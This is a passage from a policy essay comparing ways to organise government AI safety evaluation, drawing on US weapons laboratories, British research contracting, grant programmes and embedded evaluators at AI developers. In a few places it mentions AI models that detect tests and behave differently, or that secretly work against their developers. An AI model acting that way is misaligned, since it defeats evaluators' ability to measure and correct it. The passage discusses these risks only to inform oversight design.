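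Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals under consideration in early December, all of which would put a new regulator in the Department of Commerce. Jacobs and Maloy, who are among the sponsors of one of them, evidently want the Department of Energy to handle nuclear questions and Commerce to handle the rest. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The same happened to the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* of 2024, which ExecutiveGov reported would also have required a programme to evaluate AI risks.

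### How a contractor runs a government laboratory

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, which employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the 2024 bill. Contractors run 16 of them, including Los Alamos, under contracts that can last up to 20 years with extensions. The government reimburses the operator's costs and pays it a fee, part of which usually depends on performance.

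In the prison contracts that Hart and colleagues had in mind, the contractor keeps whatever it saves. An operator that is reimbursed for its costs has less reason to skimp on quality, but also less reason to avoid waste.

Most of these laboratories have the legal status of federally funded research and development centres. Federal rules give such a centre unusual access to government secrets and private suppliers' confidential data. In return, the centre may not use that access to compete with private companies and must stay free of conflicts of interest. This arrangement would suit AI testing, because a developer has more reason to show its model to people who cannot sell a competing one.

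Ideally, the government decides what it wants to know and the laboratory decides how to find out. An expert panel quoted by the Federation of American Scientists thought the most effective sponsors worked this way. Directors can also spend a small share of the budget, capped by law at 6% in 2015, on research their own staff propose. Under that cap, a laboratory with $500 million a year could spend up to $30 million of it on such research without waiting for a ministry to see the need.

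Many laboratories also open their equipment to outsiders. A scientist anywhere can apply for time on an X-ray source or a supercomputer, and a panel picks the best proposals. People who publish their results generally pay nothing for the equipment, while companies that keep their results secret pay the full cost. An AI laboratory could let academics experiment on closed models in the same way. At present, academics mostly have to ask the developers for access, and the developers may not welcome some research questions. Someone would have to check the results for dangerous details before publication, as weapons laboratories already do.

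### Vouching for weapons without exploding them

Los Alamos and Livermore have long experience with a problem much like AI evaluation. They have to vouch for nuclear weapons that nobody wants to see used.

The United States conducted more than a thousand explosive nuclear tests, the last in September 1992. To judge whether its ageing weapons would still work, scientists simulate them on some of the world's fastest computers and check the simulations against records of the old explosions. They also take stored weapons apart to examine the components, and compress plutonium with ordinary explosives in arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction.

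To study old plutonium without waiting decades, researchers mixed a faster-decaying form of the metal into samples, which made them age about 16 years every year. In 2006 the laboratories concluded that the plutonium cores of most weapons would last at least 85 years, nearly twice as long as planners had assumed. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed the work.

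Review by a rival laboratory is another safeguard. The government opened Livermore in 1952 partly because the physicist Edward Teller and his allies thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. Both laboratories designed weapons that are still in the stockpile, so each has people who know enough to challenge the other's conclusions. They wrote much of their simulation software separately, which makes it less likely that one programming error will affect both laboratories' results. A third laboratory, Sandia, is responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts. The law also requires each director to appoint a "red team" to challenge the laboratory's own assessment.

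Every year the three directors give their judgement in writing, including whether they need an explosive test to settle any doubt. The letters go to the secretaries of energy and defence, who may add comments but must forward the originals unchanged to the President. The President then sends them to Congress. No AI institute has an equivalent. A law requiring an institute's director to report by a fixed date, and barring anyone from editing the report before it is delivered, would cost very little and would not require a large laboratory.

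### The margin calculation

In 2001 the three laboratories adopted a common framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe it as a way to measure how confident the laboratories are that each critical stage of a weapon will work as intended. It draws on simulations, experiments, old test data and expert judgement.

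Scientists first identify the "gates", the conditions that each stage must meet for the weapon to work. Suppose that a part must deliver at least 40 units of energy to set off the next one, and that the best estimate is 52, give or take 5. Then

margin = 52 − 40 = 12,

ratio = 12 / 5 = 2.4.

A ratio above 1 means that the low end of the estimate, here 47, exceeds the requirement. The risk implied by a ratio of 2.4 depends on what "give or take 5" means. If 5 is the standard deviation of a bell-shaped distribution, the part has about a 0.8% chance of falling short. If 5 is half the width of a 95% interval, the chance is about one in a million, so two laboratories could report the same ratio while their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of several thousand.

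GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), an audit of the framework for Congress, found that the laboratories still differed over how to calculate and apply margins and uncertainties.

The requirement may also be uncertain. If the next part might need 36 to 44 units, and the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(5² + 4²) ≈ 6.4 and the ratio falls to 1.9.

*Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006), written at Sandia, stressed the need to separate two sources of uncertainty. Parts vary because no factory makes them exactly alike, and engineers can measure that variation by testing more parts. Engineers can also be wrong about the physics, and testing more parts under the same wrong assumption will not reveal the error.

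The National Academies reviewed the framework in the late 2000s and judged it sound and valuable. But they found that the laboratories had not identified all the gates and margins, and that the method still depended on expert judgement. A senior Sandia manager told the reviewers that quantifying uncertainty was "a goal at this point, not a reality". By then the laboratories had been using the framework for about seven years, on devices they had designed themselves.

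### A margin for an AI model

For a dangerous ability, the model has to stay below a limit, so the margin is the limit minus the estimate. In the volunteer study described earlier, a model raised people's success rate by 20 percentage points, give or take about 18. If a government set the limit at 30 points, the margin would be 10 points and the ratio of margin to uncertainty would be 10/18, or about 0.6. The best estimate is under the limit, but the uncertainty is larger than the margin, so the study has not shown that the model's true effect is under it too.

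To raise the ratio to 2, researchers would have to cut the uncertainty to 5 points, which would take about 650 volunteers in each group instead of 50. A large laboratory could pay for that, but a small institute probably could not do it for every important model.

More money will not provide the rest. Someone has to justify the limit of 30, and no engineering requirement sets it in the way that the next component sets the requirement of 40 units. The weapons laboratories can also check their simulations against a thousand real explosions, and a plutonium core cannot detect a test and behave differently, as an AI model might.

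The method fits safeguards better. A developer could promise that breaking a model's safeguards would take a skilled attacker at least 40 hours, and testers could measure how long it takes them. That time is a definite quantity, and the test itself does no harm. But an attacker who succeeds can post the technique online, and the next attacker may need only minutes.

### Oversight, security and cost

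The laboratories' technical record is better than their administrative one. In 1995 a panel under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, reported that Congress and the Department of Energy micromanaged the laboratories, which raised costs and hurt morale. It proposed handing them to a new nonprofit corporation, which Congress never created. The panel also criticised the laboratories for looking for new work after the Cold War helping American industry to compete, and told them to stick to their public missions.

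Twenty years later a congressional commission on the energy laboratories made much the same complaint about oversight. It judged the laboratories well worth having, but said that trust between them and the department had broken down and that officials were again dictating how to do the work. It also counted more than 50 earlier reviews in four decades. In its own proposal, the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges worries about micromanagement at the department and mission creep at existing centres.

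Oversight tends to grow after a scandal. In 1999, amid suspicions that China had obtained American weapon designs, a presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman criticized the laboratories' security in its report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency inside the Department of Energy. The NNSA was meant to clarify who was in charge, but it also gave the weapons laboratories another layer of officials to satisfy.

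In July 2004, staff at Los Alamos could not find two classified computer disks listed in the laboratory's records. Days later, a laser injured a student's eye. The director, Peter Nanos, stopped almost all work at the laboratory, and some of the more hazardous work did not resume until early 2005. Investigators concluded that someone had issued bar codes for the disks but nobody had ever made them. The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost about $121 million, while the NNSA put the cost at as much as $370 million. An AI laboratory would have to keep track of copies of model weights, which are easier to duplicate than disks. A similar scare could stop its testing for half a year, during which developers might release several new models.

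Changing the operator did not fix the problems at Los Alamos either. The University of California ran the laboratory alone until 2006, when a consortium that included the engineering company Bechtel took over for a much larger fee. In 2014 a drum of waste that laboratory staff had packed with the wrong absorbent, an organic cat litter, burst in an underground store and closed it for nearly three years. The NNSA let the consortium's contract end in 2018.

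Big projects have also cost much more than planned, including the Livermore laser that shows why permanence is valuable. Auditors found in 2000 that the laser's estimated cost had risen from $2.1 billion to $3.3 billion and that its completion had slipped by six years.

Some of these problems would not arise at an AI laboratory, which would have no radioactive waste and could buy most of its computers instead of inventing them. Layered oversight is the most likely to recur, because a government that entrusts several companies' most valuable secrets to one site will want to watch that site closely.

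### What the laboratories do in AI in 2026

The laboratories already do a great deal of AI research, mostly to speed up science. President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission in November 2025, and the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories into one platform, where researchers can train AI models for science and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

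All 17 Department of Energy national laboratories take part in the Genesis Mission, in teams for data, infrastructure and models. The mission had 297 projects in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, as Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*. The mission includes some evaluation. Staff at Argonne are helping to build shared tools for testing models, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission*.

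Horwath describes the Genesis Mission as a $5 billion programme, but not all of that is extra money. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* found that most of the early awards came from the Department of Energy's regular budget or the laboratories' discretionary funds. According to Zhang, the head of the mission, Darío Gil, has disputed reports that he is diverting research money to it. Either way, an AI safety programme inside these laboratories would have to compete with a presidential priority for staff, computers and discretionary funds.

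Their safety work with developers is smaller and mostly concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024 NNSA specialists began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models gave out dangerous nuclear knowledge. They then gave the company a list of warning signs, which it used to build a classifier that flags suspicious conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic said the classifier had sorted 96% of conversations correctly in preliminary tests. Those tests relied largely on artificial conversations, so they are weak evidence of how well it works in ordinary use, where nearly everyone asking about nuclear physics is harmless.

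Anthropic and the NNSA divided the work sensibly, since neither the secret designs nor the model weights had to be shared. They also did not need a new laboratory, because the government already employed the specialists. A government without such experts in biology or hacking would have to find them first, and they might be more useful in an existing biological or cybersecurity laboratory than in a new AI laboratory.

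### Would a state laboratory join the race?

A laboratory with enough computers to study frontier models might start building them, and so speed up the competition it was supposed to make safer. This risk depends first on how many chips the laboratory has.

An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. The largest cluster in the CAISI+ design, 512 chips, would manage about 2 × 10¹⁷. To reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill begins to apply, it would need

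10²⁶ / (2 × 10¹⁷) = 5 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about 16 years. Chips ten times as fast would still take more than a year and a half. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts its design with a cluster of 200,000 chips at Elon Musk's company xAI, which could do the same training in about two weeks. So a laboratory can have enough computing power to test frontier models without being able to train one.

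Blair and Hague wrote that Sentinel should assess and understand the frontier and not push capabilities further without improvements in safety. But they also wanted its researchers to invent algorithms that, at a larger scale, could match the abilities of existing models more safely. If the researchers succeeded, they would have found a new way to build powerful AI, and the government that paid for it would be under pressure to use it.

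The Genesis Mission shows how strong that pressure can be. The American government gave its laboratories a great deal of computing power for AI and asked them mainly to go faster. The order launching the mission begins by saying that America is in a "race for global technology dominance" in AI, and it calls for computers that can support large-scale training. In October 2025, Nvidia and Oracle announced plans for a machine at Argonne with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. The American Institute of Physics reported that the first awards included $30 million for a consortium led from Argonne that aims to build "self-improving AI models" for science and engineering. These are tools for scientists, though, and a model that designs alloys is much less worrying than one that improves itself at everything.

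A public laboratory would probably not speed up the AI race much, because companies already spend far more. The greater harm might be to its judgement. Its staff would be testing models that compete with their own, and ministers with a national champion to protect would have less reason to restrain the technology. The disputes over reactor safety involved a similar conflict of duties.

Parliament or Congress could limit the danger by capping the size of any training run at the laboratory and requiring it to publish a list of its runs. But under a cap, evaluators who have never trained a large model may not know where to look for its faults. Livermore's scientists can criticise a Los Alamos weapon because they have designed weapons themselves. The laboratory's evaluators could still learn a good deal from small models, which cost far less to train, and from companies' finished models. Blair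 and Hague suggested bringing in company experts for a year at a time, under a code of conduct to stop them from favouring their employers.

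## The case for a small institute that funds and checks the research of others

A large laboratory commits a government to buildings, computers and hundreds of salaries before anyone knows which lines of AI safety research will succeed. The government could instead leave most of the research to developers, universities and nonprofits, and employ a few dozen experts to choose which projects to fund and to check the results.

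Outsiders have advantages. Developers can study a model while training it. Universities employ the mathematicians, economists and psychologists whose ideas alignment research draws on. Nonprofits have also become much richer. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, several times what the American institute had in mid-2025. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). DSIT's 2023 argument that few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems is now much weaker.

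A funder can also change direction easily. It can back five groups with conflicting ideas and renew only the one that makes progress, whereas a laboratory has to find new work for the other four. In Hart and colleagues' model, the case for contractors is also stronger where new ideas matter most, as in alignment research.

Supporters of a small institute propose different jobs for it, such as paying for research, or setting standards for private testers and having them accredited. Others want governments to get advice from an independent institute like the RAND Corporation, which worked on nuclear strategy for the US Air Force. Under any of these plans, the government needs people who can tell good work from bad.

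### Lord Rothschild's customers

In 1971 Victor Rothschild, a zoologist who had coordinated research at the oil company Shell, advised the British government on getting useful results from the research it paid for. In applied research, he wrote, a department should decide what it wants and pay a contractor to produce it if possible, as any other customer would. Until then the research councils, which fund science at arm's length from ministers, had chosen much of this work. Rothschild thought even distinguished scientists were the wrong people to decide what the country needed. He left basic research out of the scheme and suggested that contractors add about 10% to their bills for research of their own choosing.

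The Spectator (1971) argued that the government should try the principle in some fields and keep it out of others, but expected ministers to adopt all of it for doctrinaire reasons. They adopted most of it in 1972. Two years later, a minister told the Commons that all government-commissioned applied research now followed the principle (Hansard, 1974).

A minister can rarely judge a research proposal, so Rothschild proposed giving each department a chief scientist. Parker (2016), in *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D*, calls this person a "proxy customer". The new post was a promotion for government scientists, who could previously see a minister only with an administrator beside them "as a nanny", according to a speaker in the Lords (Hansard, 1977).

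People now call a public body an intelligent customer if it has enough expertise of its own to commission research and judge the results. Britain's nuclear regulator expects the same of companies that run reactors. These companies may hire contractors, but their own staff must be able to specify the work, supervise it and review it.

Expertise alone did not keep the health department in control of the biomedical research it commissioned. In 1981 it gave the money for this research back to the Medical Research Council, from which Rothschild's reform had taken it. *Rothschild reversed*, a history of the episode, puts most weight on the department's senior medical officials, who belonged to the same professional elite as the people they were supposed to be buying from and let the council keep control in practice. It finds the usual explanation, that the council was more competent, only partly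 convincing. The same could easily happen at AISI, whose technical staff include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The principle also did little for research that was useful but too far from application for any department to order. The Scientist's *Britain Seeks Strategic Research Funds* reports that in the 1980s a House of Lords committee called for this "strategic research" to have its own source of money, outside both academic funding and the customer-contractor system. Much alignment research is similar, because a department can say it wants AI systems to stay under human control but can't specify the method it wants to buy.

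### Selling the laboratories

By the 1990s ministers were asking whether the state needed to own its contractors. They reviewed more than 40 public research establishments and sold or gave up several, including the Laboratory of the Government Chemist and the Transport Research Laboratory in 1996 and the Building Research Establishment (BRE) in 1997. MPs on the Commons science committee called the reviews "profoundly unsatisfactory", according to Times Higher Education's *Privatisation of research establishments is slated* (1996). They suspected that the reviews put money before science, and thought that for the research councils' institutes the disruption had almost certainly outweighed any benefit.

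The Government Chemist's laboratory did well as the company LGC, which grew to employ thousands of people and still settles official disputes over food tests under contract. A report covered in Research Professional News' *Time to consider privatising research labs, argues report* (2011) recommended considering more laboratory sales, partly because scientists who had moved with their laboratories were very positive about privatisation. But these scientists had stayed on afterwards, and those who had left might have been less enthusiastic.

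BRE, which tests building products, did badly. The public inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London, found in its final report in 2024 that much of BRE's testing of external walls had lacked scientific rigour, and that privatisation had exposed it to unscrupulous manufacturers. In one test, a maker of insulation later used on the tower had added fire-resisting boards that the test report did not fully describe. The inquiry dated the poor work from 1991, six years before privatisation, so private ownership cannot be the whole explanation. Still, BRE earned fees from the companies whose products it tested, and a private tester of AI models could too.

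The British government kept ownership of the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, and its site, but from 1995 it paid Serco, an outsourcing company, to run the laboratory. When the contract ended, the business department took over the operating company in January 2015, with the universities of Strathclyde and Surrey as partners. Ministers wanted closer links with universities and did not accuse Serco of failing.

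A separate contract for the laboratory's new buildings went much worse. The company responsible, part-owned by Serco, could not keep the temperature in some rooms steady enough for precise measurements, and the government ended the contract in 2004. Private firms and lenders bore most of the financial risk, and the National Audit Office found that they had lost about £100 million. The scientists still had to wait years for their rooms.

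The Forensic Science Service tested evidence for police in England and Wales and set up the national DNA database in 1995. The government made police forces pay for tests, let private laboratories compete and turned the service into a state-owned company. By 2010 it was losing about £2 million a month, partly because police were doing more tests themselves. Ministers announced its closure that December, and it shut in March 2012. The Commons science committee found that the Home Office had not consulted its chief scientific adviser before deciding, although Rothschild had wanted chief scientists for this kind of decision.

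The police then spent less on forensic tests and got a worse service. A House of Lords committee reported in 2019 that spending on outside tests had fallen from about £120 million in 2008 to between £50 million and £55 million. It judged the quality and delivery of forensic science inadequate and found research badly underfunded. One large supplier had gone into administration in 2018, and suspected manipulation of data at another laboratory had put about 10,000 cases under review. Each police force bought individual tests as cheaply as it could, so nobody paid for the research behind them.

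The state monopoly had not been reliable either. After ten-year-old Damilola Taylor died in London in 2000, the Forensic Science Service missed blood on a suspect's shoe. A private competitor found it, and two brothers were convicted in 2006.

### The Alignment Project

AISI started its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the programme had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Its other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian and Australian institutes, two British research funders and several philanthropies.

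Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that the programme received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. About one in 13 succeeded, with an average grant of roughly £450,000. Projects had to address one of two problems, lightly paraphrased from the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and how to design systems that do not try. The winners work in fields from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. They include the nonprofit LawZero, funded for its work on "Scientist AI", whose founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the programme's advisory board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but a funder has to keep board members out of decisions about their own organisations.

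Besides money and computing power, teams can get advice from an AISI researcher who knows the subject, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. This support makes AISI a more active customer than a body that only reads annual reports, but advising teams takes up time that researchers could spend testing models.

The first grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge the programme by its results. Its main achievement so far has been to grow from £15 million to £27 million and attract hundreds of research teams. But its funding has been too unpredictable for a professor deciding whether to take on a doctoral student for four years. In February the government promised a second round for the summer. AISI's website now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants should follow.

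Cavanaugh and Camilleri advised in November 2026 that AISI should not become a research funder. They regard its technical staff as its most critical asset and want them to do work that nobody else can. But they suggest that AISI draw up research agendas with the research agency ARIA and lend ARIA technical staff. AISI would then help decide which research to fund while ARIA handled the grants, a role close to the one Rothschild had in mind for a chief scientist.

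One episode in their article supports the opposite view. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. An institute that funds research in universities can continue its work when a developer denies it access.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Outside evaluators had usually been given little time, information or access to models, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues had complained that January in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing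 a finished model could not have caught the break-in, because the danger arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove sensitive information in agreed categories, and it decides which information falls into those categories (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture are also evaluating its work.

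The first big test of these terms came on 5 November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done this. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

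Evaluators inside a company can disagree with it in public, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two other weaknesses. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague review the person's work, but it also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

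OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four evaluators on 16 November:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
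- Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements.

OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are tighter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that it cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A critic in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards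 for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. But American bank examiners work for the government, and the bank does not decide what they may see. Their agency can act on their findings, most of which stay secret, while METR can publish its conclusions but cannot make Anthropic act on them.

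A small public institute could fill part of this gap. Two or three officials with the right clearances could read METR's unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it supported the conclusions. At OpenAI, Transluce's full findings will go only to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the company. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

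### Accreditation and a clearinghouse

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for private testing firms, especially for AI used in critical infrastructure. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which already checks laboratories and certification bodies, could then certify the firms that met them. The state would need only enough staff to write and update the requirements.

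The Grenfell inquiry found that UKAS's assessments of organisations in the building trade had lacked rigour and relied too much on those organisations' candour. Accreditation mostly checks whether a firm has sound procedures, and provides little evidence of how hard the firm tries on a particular day, especially when the customer wants a good result.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses that problem by taking the choice of tester away from the developer. A new federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The proposal compares this with company accounts, which are audited by outside firms supervised by an independent board.

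Good evidence for the idea comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to have their pollution audited but chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with 473 of these factories. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories then polluted less.

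The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show that assigning auditors would be enough without the repeat measurements. AI also has far fewer competent auditors than Gujarat had. If only four or five organisations can assess a frontier model, each will work with the same developers repeatedly, even if someone else appoints them. Since the American scheme would be voluntary, a developer with something to hide could stay out.

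### A RAND for AI

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, argues that governments lack ideas more than test results. He proposes an independent institute of about 14 scholars, costing about $12 million a year, to study the incentives of companies and countries. It would not need access to models. His precedent is RAND, whose researchers and their associates took about 15 years to develop concepts such as "second-strike capability", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

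Wallsten wants a permanent endowment and a site away from any capital city, because institutes housed in governments and universities have proved insecure. The American government repurposed its AI Safety Institute less than two years after creating it, and Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. At a payout of 4% a year, the endowment would have to be $300 million to provide $12 million a year.

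RAND's early work shows why independence matters even when the customer is competent. In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND where it should build overseas bases for its bombers. A team under Albert Wohlstetter concluded that a surprise attack could destroy bombers on the ground at overseas bases, so the Air Force should keep them in the United States and use the overseas bases mainly for refueling. Under a strict reading of Rothschild's rule, the contractor would have answered only the question about sites.

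But Wohlstetter's team could use secret information about bombers and their routes, whereas Wallsten's scholars would have no special access to companies. They wouldn't need it to study rivalry between states. Other questions on his list, such as whether a developer's safety rules constrain it, would be harder to answer because the scholars would depend on what METR and others were allowed to publish.

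### Judging research without doing it

Critics of a small institute expect its judgement to worsen once its staff stop doing research. For example, the British defence ministry turned most of its laboratories into a company, QinetiQ, in 2001 and began selling it two years later. Around that time, the ministry paid the manufacturer BAE Systems to write a safety case, a structured argument that the Nimrod patrol aircraft was safe to fly, and paid QinetiQ to check the work independently. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died.

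Every step of the safety case had taken place on paper, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved, that QinetiQ had approved the work without properly reading it, and that the ministry's own team had not scrutinised either company. AI developers now write safety cases too, and the documents that Transluce will see include OpenAI's.

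The American defence research agency DARPA has no laboratories of its own. About 100 programme managers oversee roughly 250 programmes, which cost several billion dollars a year. Most of the managers come from universities, companies or other parts of government and leave within about five years, before their knowledge is badly out of date. But DARPA relies on military laboratories to manage many of its contracts and judge technical progress, so its small staff can draw on the expertise of a much larger one.

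Checking takes fewer people than testing. If a contractor has falsified 10% of its results and an institute repeats *n* of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false result is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

With 22 repeats this is about 90%, whether the contractor ran 500 tests or 50,000. The calculation assumes that the institute can recognise a false result when it repeats the test, which is reasonable for invented data but much less so when a tester gave up too early in trying to draw out a dangerous ability. Officials who are out of practice would probably give up at the same point and confirm the result. To catch such errors, the institute's staff have to be at least as good at testing as the people they check, and they are unlikely to stay that good without running difficult evaluations of their own.

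## Whether a government laboratory can report unwelcome findings

Good testers are of little use if their superiors can suppress bad results. Measurement institutes, forecasting services, surveillance agencies and large laboratories all depend on public staff who report results truthfully to the people who need them. If ministers often soften or delay bad news, there is a much stronger case for leaving the work to outsiders such as METR, which was free to tell the public that Anthropic had redacted its evidence.

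Rishi Sunak, who created Britain's institute as prime minister, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework" and that the job belongs to democratic institutions. But governments have a stake in the results too, because they want these companies' investment and often buy their products. Officials may also fear alarming people, as the American army did when it banned the word "tornado" from forecasts.

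### A powder for car batteries

In 1947 a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie, began selling AD-X2, a powder he claimed could double or triple the life of a car battery. APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024) describes how he asked the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, to exempt it from a notice that dismissed all such additives. The Bureau had been testing additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. AD-X2 was mainly a mixture of two common salts and made no measurable difference either.

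Ritchie organised a letter-writing campaign, and 29 members of Congress had contacted the Bureau by early 1952. Its new director, the physicist Allen Astin, agreed to one more test, using a procedure Ritchie proposed. According to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, an official history, staff treated half of the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which. A panel that included Ritchie's people then inspected plates from ten batteries, five treated and five untreated, and could not tell which were treated. The panel had a 1 in 252 chance of picking the right five by guessing, so a correct pick would have been strong evidence of an effect.

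Ritchie rejected the result because the Bureau had altered one step, the rule for replacing acid with water. Astin thought they had agreed on the change, but they had not put it in writing. Senate committee staff then arranged tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found some effects in very dilute acid. In a press release, the committee presented these effects as proof that AD-X2 worked, but left out a comment by one of the professors involved, who could not connect them with any benefit in normal use.

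In February 1953 the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's tests, began returning Ritchie's mail marked "Fraudulent". By then the Bureau reported to a new commerce secretary, President Eisenhower's appointee Sinclair Weeks. He had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it, according to the historian Martin (2025). Weeks helped get the fraud order suspended within three days. In March one of his assistant secretaries stopped the Bureau from telling the public anything about battery additives, and then asked Astin to resign. Weeks told senators that the Bureau's scientists were not objective enough because "they discount entirely the play of the market place".

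Scientific societies protested, and as many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. The threat was most serious in the divisions that worked on guided missiles. Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused to arrange this unless Astin stayed on for the time being. Weeks gave way on 17 April, a day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. He made the reinstatement permanent in August, and Astin ran the Bureau until 1969. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the Academy's committee called the Bureau's tests "excellent" and agreed with the Bureau that AD-X2 was worthless.

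Astin kept his job, but Ritchie also stayed in business. The Post Office cancelled the fraud order two months before the Academy's committee finished its report, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint against Ritchie in 1956. As far as NIST's historian could establish, nobody ever lifted the ban on the Bureau's circulars about additives. Martin calls the outcome "a political and institutional victory" and points out that the scientists did not win it on the facts. They persuaded politicians to leave the Bureau alone, but convinced few of them that its findings on battery additives were right.

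The main reform was to have committees appointed by scientific societies review each part of the Bureau every year. Another committee recommended that the commerce secretary share responsibility for policy on product tests, so that the Bureau could deal only with the science. Eventually the Bureau stopped testing commercial products. This protected it from another dispute like the one with Ritchie, but ordinary buyers lost the findings that had been most useful to them. An AI institute could protect itself in the same way by publishing methods and never naming a model.

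### Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and license reactors. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, an emergency system had to flood the core before the fuel melted. Nobody had tried this on a full-sized reactor, so the Commission relied on computer calculations.

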